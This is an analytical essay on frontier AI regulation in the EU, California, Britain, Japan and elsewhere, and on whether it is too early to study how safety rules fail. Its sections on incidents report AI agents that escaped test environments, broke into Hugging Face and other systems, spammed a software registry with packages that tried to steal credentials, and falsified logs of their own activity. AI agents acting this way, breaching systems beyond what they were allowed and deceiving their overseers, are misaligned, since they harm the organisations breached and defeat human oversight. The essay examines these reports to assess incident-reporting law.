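Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and all of it was in force by September. Most of its duties fall on the government, which must run an AI strategy headquarters under the prime minister and draw up a national plan. Companies must cooperate with the government's measures. Under Article 16, the government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then offer guidance and advice.

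The act is in force, but it imposes no duty on frontier developers that a court or regulator could enforce. It has no fines and gives no official the power to order a model off the market.

This verdict may give too much weight to formal law. Japanese ministries have long governed by informal advice, and companies that depend on a ministry's goodwill tend to follow it. Publicity can also hurt a company. This informal pressure is weakest on foreign companies that need little from a Japanese ministry, and most frontier developers are foreign.

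### The United Kingdom: an institute without powers

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The task force that preceded it started with £100 million, a large sum for a public body that tests AI models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, treats the new name as one sign of a general move away from the language of AI safety.

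The institute tests models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and developers can fix the problems it finds before release. But it has no statutory power to demand access to a model, delay a release or fine anyone. Developers give access voluntarily, and most of those that promised it at Bletchley were reportedly slow to provide it. If the institute found that a filter against weapons requests didn't work, the company could still release the model without fixing it.

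More money would not change this. Parliament would have to pass a statute giving the institute, or a separate regulator, a right of access and the power to penalise companies that refuse it. The EU's AI Office has both, but only about 40 people working on AI safety. Britain built expertise before legal power, while the EU did the reverse. Companies may talk more freely to testers who cannot punish them, which is a reason to keep enforcement separate from testing rather than to go without it.

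The Labour Party's manifesto for the 2024 UK election called for "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After winning, Labour repeated the plan in that July's King's Speech, which sets out the government's programme. Two years later there was still no such law, and the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill.

On 14 September, a week after the update, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Because the committee draws members from both houses, its report puts pressure on ministers, but it cannot bind them. Even if the government had accepted its recommendations at once, a bill of that size would normally have taken many months to pass. British data protection and online safety laws still apply to AI products, but they do not require developers to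 control catastrophic risks.

### Have other countries passed frontier laws?

General AI laws took effect in Kazakhstan and Vietnam in early 2026. Both classify AI systems mainly by how risky their use is, and neither appears to impose separate duties for catastrophic risks from frontier models. Canada's government proposed a broad AI act in 2022, but the bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. English-language lawyers may have overlooked a national statute somewhere, but one that forced a leading developer to change anything would probably have drawn attention.

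The think tank CSIS sees an "emerging global baseline" for frontier developers, consisting of a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. It compared nine documents up to June 2026: six American state bills, a chapter of the EU's code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. The comparison is good evidence that American legislators, Brussels and the industry agree, but "global" is too strong while China and Japan have no equivalent duties and Britain has no frontier law.

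### The Council of Europe's convention

The first treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign. The treaty is not yet in force, so it does not yet bind anyone. Newspapers often call it the first binding AI treaty, which describes its legal form.

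A country that signs a treaty supports its aims but becomes a party only by ratifying it, which often takes a vote in parliament. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the EU had ratified it, and China and South Korea had not signed. The EU ratified on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

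The convention needs five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains. The EU, which is not a member state, counts as one of the five, so four more are needed. The convention then enters into force after a wait of at least three months. Even if four countries had ratified it in October, it could not have entered into force before February 2027.

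Signing a treaty has some legal effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose before it decides whether to ratify. Portfolio reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law", because governments get credit for supporting a binding treaty while its mechanisms go unused. He has a point, but slow parliaments also partly explain why the mechanisms go unused.

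### Would the convention reach private developers?

The Council of Europe's AI convention would apply to companies only through national law. Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf (Council of Europe, 2024). For other private companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles to those companies or take "other appropriate measures".

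In the declarations so far, Norway has said it will apply the principles to private actors, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will apply them through its AI Act and other existing law, so ratification gave OpenAI or Mistral no new duty in Europe. Ratification could make the EU's law slightly harder to weaken or repeal, because a weaker AI Act might put the EU in breach of the treaty.

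Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) also criticises the convention for unclear scope and a "blanket exemption" for national security. The adopted wording is somewhat narrower. A party is "not required" to apply the convention to its national security work but may choose to, and that work must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all.

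The convention's exemption for research is more relevant to frontier models. The convention does not apply to systems not yet made available for use, unless the testing has "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". That wording fits a model's escape from a test better than the disputed exemption in the EU's AI Act does, because an agent that enters other organisations' computers can easily expose private data, and privacy is a human right.

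Still, the treaty concerns human rights in general, with no computation threshold or list of catastrophic risks. Article 16 requires parties to have measures for assessing and reducing risks, and to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. A government could consider both, reject them, and still comply. Once the treaty enters into force, a conference of the parties will interpret it and monitor how countries carry it out, but it will not be a court and cannot fine a developer.

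### What the United States and China agreed

The United States and China, the two countries with the most frontier developers, have a much more limited agreement. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026 and established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Its purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). The governments also agreed to set up a channel to communicate about incidents and to hold the next exchange by November.

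The two governments committed to talk, but neither promised to impose a duty on its companies. The published lines contain no limit on training, shared safety test, inspection or definition of an incident. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the agreement as published would not require the US government to report it within a set time or stop the developer from running the agent again.

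A channel could still be valuable. Suppose an AI agent from one country attacks the other's power grid without anyone ordering it to. The victims might reasonably suspect an act of war. A quick call from officials who know what happened could prevent retaliation, as the hotline between Washington and Moscow was meant to do for nuclear accidents. Those officials would know only if their own country's companies had told the government, so a domestic reporting duty would make the channel more useful.

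Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a fuller agenda before the trip: preventing misunderstandings, sharing best practices for testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and establishing the direct channel. So the channel was still an aim about two months after the presidents had agreed to it.

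Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In 2024, by contrast, President Biden and Xi put on record that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An unwritten understanding can influence generals if both leaders repeat it to them, but outsiders cannot check its terms, and the two sides can remember them differently.

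The Chinese account is broader. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". China's regulators have not yet turned that aim into a specific duty for the country's developers. Trump, speaking in Shenzhen, opposed "any form of globalist regulation", so a treaty with sanctions is unlikely while he is president.

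Export controls are the binding American rules that affect Chinese developers most. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Such controls may slow the training of Chinese frontier models, but they don't set a safety standard for those models.

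## What the rules in force require and what they have changed

An invented case makes the laws easier to compare. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3×10^26 FLOP, which is thirty times the EU's threshold and three times California's. The developer puts the model on sale in Europe and the United States on 1 December 2026. A week later, an agent running on the model is gathering data for a customer when it guesses a password, enters another company's servers and copies some files. Nobody gets hurt, and the hacked company spends $2 million on repairs.

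### What the developer owed before release

The developer's first deadline comes from the EU, during training. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP. If training takes ninety days at a steady pace, the model passes that threshold on the third day, and the developer will have known this in advance from its plans. By 1 December, it must also have tested the model, documented the results, acted on the systemic risks it found and secured the weights. If it signed the Code of Practice, it must also have told the AI Office by then why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

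In California, the company must already have a safety framework on its website, and its release report is due by 1 December. Because the company has revenue above $500 million, the report must include the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. A smaller developer's report would need only basic product information and no test results, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers Of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

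The company doesn't need anyone's approval to launch the model in the EU or California. If it also launched in South Korea, it would have to manage the model's risks and report to the ministry, though nobody can enforce those duties before late January 2027. In China, an official could refuse the launch, because a public chatbot must pass the security assessment there first.

### Is the break-in a reportable incident?

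The EU requires developers to report "serious incidents", but the AI Act defines the term only for AI systems, not for the models inside them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, explains that lawmakers added the rules on models after ChatGPT came out and never adapted the definition. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

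- death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Copying files from a server doesn't clearly fit any of them. "Property" here seems to mean physical objects, and nothing physical was damaged. If the files were patients' medical records, the company might have to report the break-in as a breach of fundamental rights.

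The Commission's guidelines fill much of this gap. They treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents and give cyberattacks as an example. The Code of Practice has similar wording. Neither document binds a court, but the Commission is the only enforcer of these duties and says it will follow its own guidelines, so a prudent company would report the break-in. The Act requires a report "without undue delay", and the code gives signatories five days after they learn of their model's part in a serious cybersecurity breach.

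California's SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about, with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

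Nobody was hurt in the example and the damage was $2 million, so only deception could make the break-in reportable. If the agent hid its activity from the developer's monitoring, the company would still have to decide whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. LawAI doubts that any developer can make that judgment with confidence. A company that would rather not report can easily argue that it doesn't have to.

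If the incident did qualify, the company would have 15 days to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone's life were in imminent danger. LawAI points out that the company need only give the incident's date, explain why it qualifies, disclose any link to internal use and describe what happened in a "short and plain" way. Under SB 53, the office can't demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

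New York and Illinois copied most of California's text, so their laws will probably have the same gap from January. South Korea's Article 32 requires a system for detecting and responding to safety incidents, but it appears to set no deadline for reporting them to the ministry. China, Japan and the United Kingdom seem to have no incident-reporting duty aimed at frontier developers, although general cybersecurity or data protection law may require the victim of an incident to report it.

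| | Reportable? | Deadline | Who receives the report | Largest fine for this company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Probably, on the Commission's reading | "Without undue delay"; five days under the code | AI Office | $1.2 billion (3% of turnover) |
| California | Probably not | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation (0.0025% of revenue) |
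| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Probably not | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million (0.0025%), then $3 million (0.0075%) for each later violation |
| South Korea | No separate duty to report it | None | Ministry of Science and ICT, in general reports on risk management | About $20,000 (0.00005%), for defying an order |

The maximum EU fine equals about eleven days of the company's revenue, and California's maximum equals about thirteen minutes. The Commission would have to show intent or negligence, and it would be very unlikely to impose the maximum for one late report about some copied files. In California, the company would probably owe nothing for not reporting, because no report was due. It could still owe $1 million if it had promised in its framework to stop agents from entering outside systems without permission but had never built the safeguard.

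### The Hugging Face breach under the same laws

The real breach of July 2026 was larger than the invented one but raises the same legal questions. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when hundreds of agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. They were active in its systems for about two and a half days, apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

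Whether EU law required OpenAI to report this depends on two points. The first is whether a cyberattack by a model counts as a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines suggest it does, but a company could argue that the Act's definition suggests otherwise.

The second is whether the Act covered the models. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI says it never meant to release. But some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents got into Hugging Face. LawAI considers Sol the more natural trigger for the duty to report. Once Sol brought the incident under the Act, a report that left out the internal model would have omitted the main model involved. This reasoning is persuasive, but it depends on the coincidence that some of the agents ran on a released model. If OpenAI had run the same test with the internal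 model alone, it would have had a much better case for not reporting.

OpenAI did tell the AI Office. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to Commission officials, both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations, informed them before the incidents became public. The AI Office gained the power to fine only on 2 August, so when OpenAI reported, nobody could yet punish it for staying silent.

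SB 53 probably did not require a report. The breach caused no known injuries and nothing near $1 billion in damage. The best argument for a duty to report is deception, since some agents falsified the transcripts of their own activity. OpenAI could reply that this did not materially increase catastrophic risk. The duty also might not apply at all, because it covers only models above 10^26 FLOP, and the public doesn't know whether the internal model passed that threshold.

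It is not publicly clear whether OpenAI reported the breach to California's emergency office anyway. The public would not learn of a report through the law, which provides only for an anonymised annual summary, first due by 1 January 2027. The office may share individual reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not with other developers whose test environments may have the same flaw.

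### Incidents that regulators learned of late or never

The Hugging Face incident was the most famous of many, and the EU's reporting duty worked less well for the others. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, to store results and leave hints for later agents. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent an incident report but declined to say when it had arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay.

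In another case, in May, OpenAI's agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. Euractiv presents this as a failure to follow EU rules, which may be right, but the Act is vague enough about what counts as a serious incident that OpenAI could argue it owed no report. LawAI adds that OpenAI has not said whether it reported its agents' breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

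According to California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI had made 27 of these incidents public, at most about a third, by the time he sued. Many of the 80 may have been trivial, and losing control of an agent is not the same as a successful attack. But the state learned the number by investigating, because SB 53 does not require developers to report a loss of control that injures nobody.

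A duty to report, such as the one in SB 53, also achieves nothing if the developer fails to notice the incident. According to the complaint, OpenAI has said it realised what its agents had done only after Hugging Face told it, days later. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Anthropic found its three break-ins by going back through more than 140,000 test runs, apparently prompted by OpenAI's disclosure.

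LawAI therefore recommends adding a duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures. It also wants California to require reports of certain events, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's controls, even if no one is harmed. A company can observe such events directly, without estimating the risk of catastrophe. LawAI wrote these proposals in response to California's Executive Order N-9-26, which requires a state agency to recommend an updated definition that covers loss of control.

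### What the authorities did

American officials turned to older laws. In early August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the breach (MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026)). They warned that the company might have violated "consumer protection and data-privacy statutes" (quoted in City & State PA (2026)). California had the only frontier safety law in force, which only its own attorney general can enforce.

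Bonta announced an investigation in September, issued a subpoena in October and sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of violating California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The suit also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. Neither is a direct claim under SB 53.

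Bonta's choice of laws makes sense because SB 53 lets him seek fines, but he wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from risky ones, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) explains. The fines he seeks are small, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the fines would total $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement or every person misled as a violation.

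In the suit, Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI replies that it has engaged constructively with his office and that he is singling it out for a problem every major developer has found. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

Four days before Bonta sued, advocacy groups filed a similar case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI's business. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders under the same consumer law. Private groups cannot sue for fines under SB 53, but this older law lets them go to court.

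On 4 September, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, responded to the breach by calling on the leading companies to negotiate a voluntary safety pact with independent verification. They said the pact would not replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)).

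The EU's AI Office used its new powers to demand information from OpenAI and Anthropic. By early December, it had not announced a finding that either company had broken the AI Act.

### The record on compliance

Publication is the easiest duty to check. Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published safety frameworks by late 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so a framework on a company's website in 2026 is poor evidence that the law caused the company to publish it. It is harder to check whether companies follow their frameworks, and SB 53 does not require an outside audit.

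The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of its own safety commitments. Fortune reported that a violation could expose the company to millions of dollars in fines (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" with frontier safety laws. No ruling seems to have settled the dispute, and when Bonta sued OpenAI nine months later, his two claims rested on other laws.

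As of December 2026, no company appears to have been fined under SB 53 or the EU's duties for general-purpose models. South Korea's ministry has promised not to impose fines yet. The lack of fines may be because enforcement is new, since SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the Commission has had its enforcement powers for four months. It could also mean that companies obey the rules, that the rules demand little, or that nobody can see the violations.

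### Can anyone score the rules?

In 2026, one analyst tried to measure how well existing rules cover the risks of AI. The analyst scored 21 prominent governance documents, including the EU AI Act, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the Bletchley Declaration, against 29 kinds of risk. A document got 0 for a risk it did not mention, 1 for a risk it only mentioned, 2 if it contained specific provisions on the risk, and 3 if enforcement backed those provisions. The average score across all 609 pairs of document and risk was 0.64.

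When the analyst grouped the risks into eight broad categories, 58% of the combinations scored 0 and 2% scored 3. Nearly all the top scores went to two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Risks to alignment and control scored highest, averaging 1.04, and economic risks scored lowest, averaging 0.30.

The low average is a poor measure of coverage. Suppose one perfect law scored 3 on every risk and the other twenty documents scored 0. Every risk would have an enforceable rule, yet the average would be only 0.14. Adding more unenforceable declarations about a single topic would lower the average further, even though every existing rule would remain in force. The average also gives a voluntary declaration the same weight as a statute.

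A more useful result is that eleven of the risks scored close to zero in all 21 documents. These risks include monitoring for models that deceive their developers and coordination between countries in a crisis. These are real gaps, at least among the documents sampled.

The published scores also contradict each other. The analyst gives Anthropic's policy an average of 2.3 on alignment and control, but also says that no company policy scored 3 on any individual risk, which would make 2 the highest possible average. The scores may still be roughly right, and the analyst published the reasoning behind them so that others could check it. But they reflect one person's reading of the texts, and they don't measure whether enforcement works, since a top score means only that a document provides for it.

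A deeper objection is that there is no agreement on what adequate AI regulation would be. Most international indexes count laws and strategies, which measures how active governments are. The scholar Cary Coglianese distinguishes between what regulators do, how companies respond, and whether the original problem shrinks, and he considers the last the best test. International banking rules turn the vague aim of a safe bank into an auditable standard of this general kind, a minimum amount of capital, but AI safety has no equivalent number.

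This objection rules out a single score for adequacy, but not narrower measurements. Regulators could measure the days between an incident and the report, the share of incidents that developers detect themselves, and the number of escapes per thousand test runs. The share of OpenAI's incidents that are public, 27 out of more than 80, is a crude example of such a measurement. A low share would show that outsiders know little about what happens in testing, though it would not prove that the law is inadequate. A later count could show whether outsiders had learned more.

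### Which duties changed what companies do

The duties to publish a safety framework and a report with each model mostly required what the leading developers were already doing. But the law changed the consequences of breaking a promise. When the watchdog accused OpenAI in February, the company had to defend its compliance with a statute, whereas two years earlier it would have faced only embarrassment. This may lead companies to keep their promises more carefully or to make vaguer ones.

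The EU's testing duties also overlap with what the leading developers were already doing. The newer requirement is that signatories of the code must send a regulator their test results and their reasons for releasing a model. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this has led a company to run a better test or delay a release.

Of the requirements in force, incident reporting is the most likely to have changed what companies do. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach and filed a report on the German wiki, and the AI Act gave it a legal reason to do both. The law's effect is hard to isolate because OpenAI also published a long account of the breach, so it might have told the AI Office anyway. The RubyGems case suggests that the duty is weakest when a company doesn't plan to publicise an incident, which is when regulators need it most. California's reporting requirement has had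 no visible effect so far.

SB 53's whistleblower protections may have changed conduct inside companies, but the evidence isn't available yet. The attorney general's first anonymised report on what employees have disclosed is due in 2027.

OpenAI made its biggest safety changes of 2026 after the breach. It isolated its test environments more strictly, restricted their internet access and increased monitoring. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act specifies any of these measures, and no regulator had ordered them. The prospect of EU fines and state lawsuits probably added pressure, but so did the embarrassment of accidentally attacking another company. No frontier safety law in force in Europe or the United States is publicly known to have kept a model off the market.

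## Whether it is too early to study how safety rules could fail

California's reporting duty had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but it probably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. The gap is in the law's definition of an incident, and a careful reader could have spotted it before the law passed. But looking for faults takes time away from getting rules passed, and a list of faults may help people who want no rules.

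### Four stories of rules that backfire

The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) made an early attempt to map such failures. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* tells four short stories in which AI rules make human extinction more likely. The stories are deliberately exaggerated to illustrate patterns. 1a3orn doesn't expect all of them to happen, but does expect more than one of the patterns if heavy regulation passes.

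The first story is about rules that misdirect safety work. Alice, on a company's safety team, suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities nobody has found yet. She and a colleague have spent a combined three months looking and found nothing. Her manager orders her to drop the search and fix a different defect. The model has become slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings, and a federal agency won't approve the launch until it improves. Everyone knows the agency's rules are out of date. 1a3orn thinks real laws will often misdirect safety work like this, partly because there are nearly as many theories of AI safety as there are theorists.

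In another story, a small laboratory asks an agency for computing power to run a harmless experiment on how models work internally. The agency keeps refusing, while large AI companies and defence contractors get approval by filling in a web form. Officials favour organisations they understand, and the forms suit the requests those organisations make. One character explains that the agency has procedures but no purpose because the coalition that created it had incompatible goals.

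The third story begins with a hit film in which an AI kills everyone. The film frightens the United States into shutting down its AI companies and banning anyone from connecting more than a handful of advanced chips. Researchers emigrate, and India, China and other countries keep developing AI. Within four years AI is as dangerous as before, but the United States has lost its influence over how others build it. 1a3orn doesn't think this exact version is particularly likely.

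The last story, about entrenchment, begins with a law that forbids training large models without a licence. The law eliminates the free models that anyone could download and modify, so customers have to buy from a few big companies. Three of those companies end up making more than half of everything manufactured in America.

Another essay, *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, predicts that companies will pass off dangerous new models as slightly improved old ones to avoid costly recertification. Its example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice after Boeing presented it as a variant of an older design. One reader replied that regulation has still made flying extremely safe overall. That is a good reply to the claim that capture makes a regulator worthless, but AI researchers don't agree on what makes a model safe, as engineers largely do about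 aircraft.

### Are worlds without rules "even more doomed"?

*AI Regulation is Unsafe*, an essay by the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), set off a longer argument. He defended it in the comments by arguing that companies are better than governments at taking future costs into account. A farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil, he said, because that would lower the price of the farm, but a politician about to leave office has nothing comparable to sell. Tabarrok accepted that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways, but he thought the question was whether governments could improve them.

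The farm is a poor model for catastrophic risk. A company can lose no more than it is worth, so its share price cannot reflect damage greater than its value. And if a disaster killed everyone, there would be no buyers left to mark the price down.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that people who want regulation know that governments are flawed and that companies often capture their regulators. He summarised their case as "we have to try", because "worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

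Kokotajlo's reply shows that a rule that will probably fail can still be worth passing, depending on how it might fail. Suppose a rule has a 70% chance of changing nothing, a 20% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points, and a 10% chance of raising it by five. On average, it lowers the risk by half a point. If the last two chances are swapped, it raises the risk by half a point. Nobody can tell which kind of rule they are supporting without studying how it might backfire.

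Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected to the form of the argument. He thinks people who believe everything is doomed should try hardest not to make things worse, since their best hope is that they are mistaken. He believes the strict regulation that the most worried people want has a significant chance of producing a totalitarian government, or of putting AI in the hands of officials who are worse than companies at making it safe. He had also seen very little writing on how regulatory capture could increase the danger.

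Kokotajlo answered that he had called regulation risky, not terrible, and that surgeons rightly operate on patients who would otherwise die. The comparison works only if unregulated AI is that dangerous, which is what they disagree about. Matthew Barnett, who also took part, argued that roughly 0.7% of people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent those deaths, a one-year pause would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points to benefit people alive today. Kokotajlo guessed that a well-timed pause would lower the risk by at least ten points. Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10%, so a pause would have to remove nearly all of it to achieve that reduction, but he thought a pause might still lower it by more than 0.7 points.

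These figures are guesses about a pause. The frontier AI laws in force in Europe and America have not visibly delayed any model, so they need to reduce the risk far less than a pause would to be worth having.

Kokotajlo had already thought about how rules could fail, and this shaped which rules he asked for, even though "we have to try" might seem to make such study unnecessary. He said he had at times considered capture the most likely outcome, which had made him question whether his own work was helping. At minimum, he proposed requiring companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could build AGI in secret, and to publish their reasons for believing their AIs will behave as intended. He also saw some appeal in a simple pause, because companies find it harder to bend than a complicated rule.

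### The argument that the mapping is premature

Nobody in these exchanges states the full case for putting off such work, so what follows is a reconstruction. It has three premises:

1. No binding rules on AI safety exist.
2. The ways a rule can fail matter only once there is a rule.
3. People who want safer AI have little time and political influence, and studying failures uses up both.

It follows that they should get a rule first and worry about its faults afterwards. Parts of this argument appear in the debate. One reply to *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* says that the best argument for regulation is that it slows AI down even when lawmakers regulate badly. Barnett, in the comments on his *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, reports that several people have recommended "stupid legislation that slows down AI incidentally". If slowing AI is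 all that matters, most faults in a law are harmless. But a law that only makes companies publish documents they already write won't slow them much, so even people who only want to slow AI have to check what a bill would do.

The claim that no rules exist was nearly true of frontier safety in 2023, though China already regulated deepfakes, recommendation algorithms and public chatbots. By February 2025 it was harder to defend. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) checked seven jurisdictions for fifteen measures that would help governments learn about AI risks. It credited the EU with nine in full and five in part, and the United States with only one, a government institute for AI safety. Since January 2026, California alone has had at least partial versions of seven of the fifteen measures, including incident reports, whistleblower protection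 and published plans for reducing risk.

There is still no general rule in Europe or America that forbids releasing a model that fails a safety standard. Someone who thinks it is too early to study how safety rules could fail could fall back on this narrower point, but it no longer supports waiting, because legislators who want such a ban can now learn from several weaker rules.

Possible failures matter before a rule exists, because faults are easiest to fix while a bill is still a draft. For example, the meaning of "new" in the FRONTIER Act's clause on state laws is disputed, and a sponsor can settle it now by changing a sentence. After enactment, someone would have to win a lawsuit or get an amendment through both chambers.

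Bad wording in a law can last a long time. Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) gives the example of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 with strong support from both parties. Its ban on getting around digital locks is still law and applies even when the copying itself would be legal. Some critics say the ban has discouraged research on cryptography worldwide.

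People do predict failures badly before a rule exists. 1a3orn's stories centre on licences and permits, which none of the American frontier laws has introduced, and none of the stories includes a reporting duty too narrow to cover the year's most famous incident. An enacted law gives critics better material. For example, the drafters of the FRONTIER Act had California's text to work from, and their bill partly closes the gap that lets a rich laboratory with no sales escape California's fines.

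**Attention is scarce.** The best defence of this premise is political. Every bill has faults, so anyone with a long list of possible failures can oppose every bill while claiming to want a better one. Casper and colleagues describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used against rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They print three statements with the subject blacked out, and readers have trouble telling which is which. The statements come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a physicist's 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter from members of Congress against California's earlier AI bill, SB 1047.

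In New York, for example, lawmakers deleted the RAISE Act's ban on dangerous releases after Governor Hochul complained that the original version was too vague.

Some critics oppose preemptive AI regulation altogether. The economist John Cochrane, as summarised in *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, would instead rely on competition, the rule of law and stronger democratic institutions. He can cite any new example of a bad rule as evidence for his view. But one reader who shared his doubts about regulators favoured an international pause, because it demands less technical skill from governments.

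Opponents will list a bill's faults whether or not supporters do, and supporters who have never looked for faults will have no amendments ready when an opponent finds one. Supporters can make their own lists harder to misuse by proposing a repair for each fault and comparing the bill with having no rule. 1a3orn does neither in the essay, and asks readers who think of a fix to consider whether similar problems would defeat it too. That question is useful to someone drafting a bill, but a lobbyist can use it against any bill. Someone replying to *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* asked bluntly about the missing comparison: "Did you actually mention a downside vs. no regulation?"

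How to divide scarce attention also depends on whether rules will come anyway. Barnett argued in 2023 that they would, so people worried about AI should work on the quality of the rules. He cited President Biden's executive order on AI, the Bletchley summit and hearings in Congress. Readers replied that these things "did not 'just happen'" and that he was assuming success too early. What has happened since partly supports both views. The EU and three American states have passed frontier laws, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Congress has still passed no such law. Advocates still need to ask for rules, but enough rules pass that somebody should also be reading the drafts.

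### The four stories and the laws since enacted

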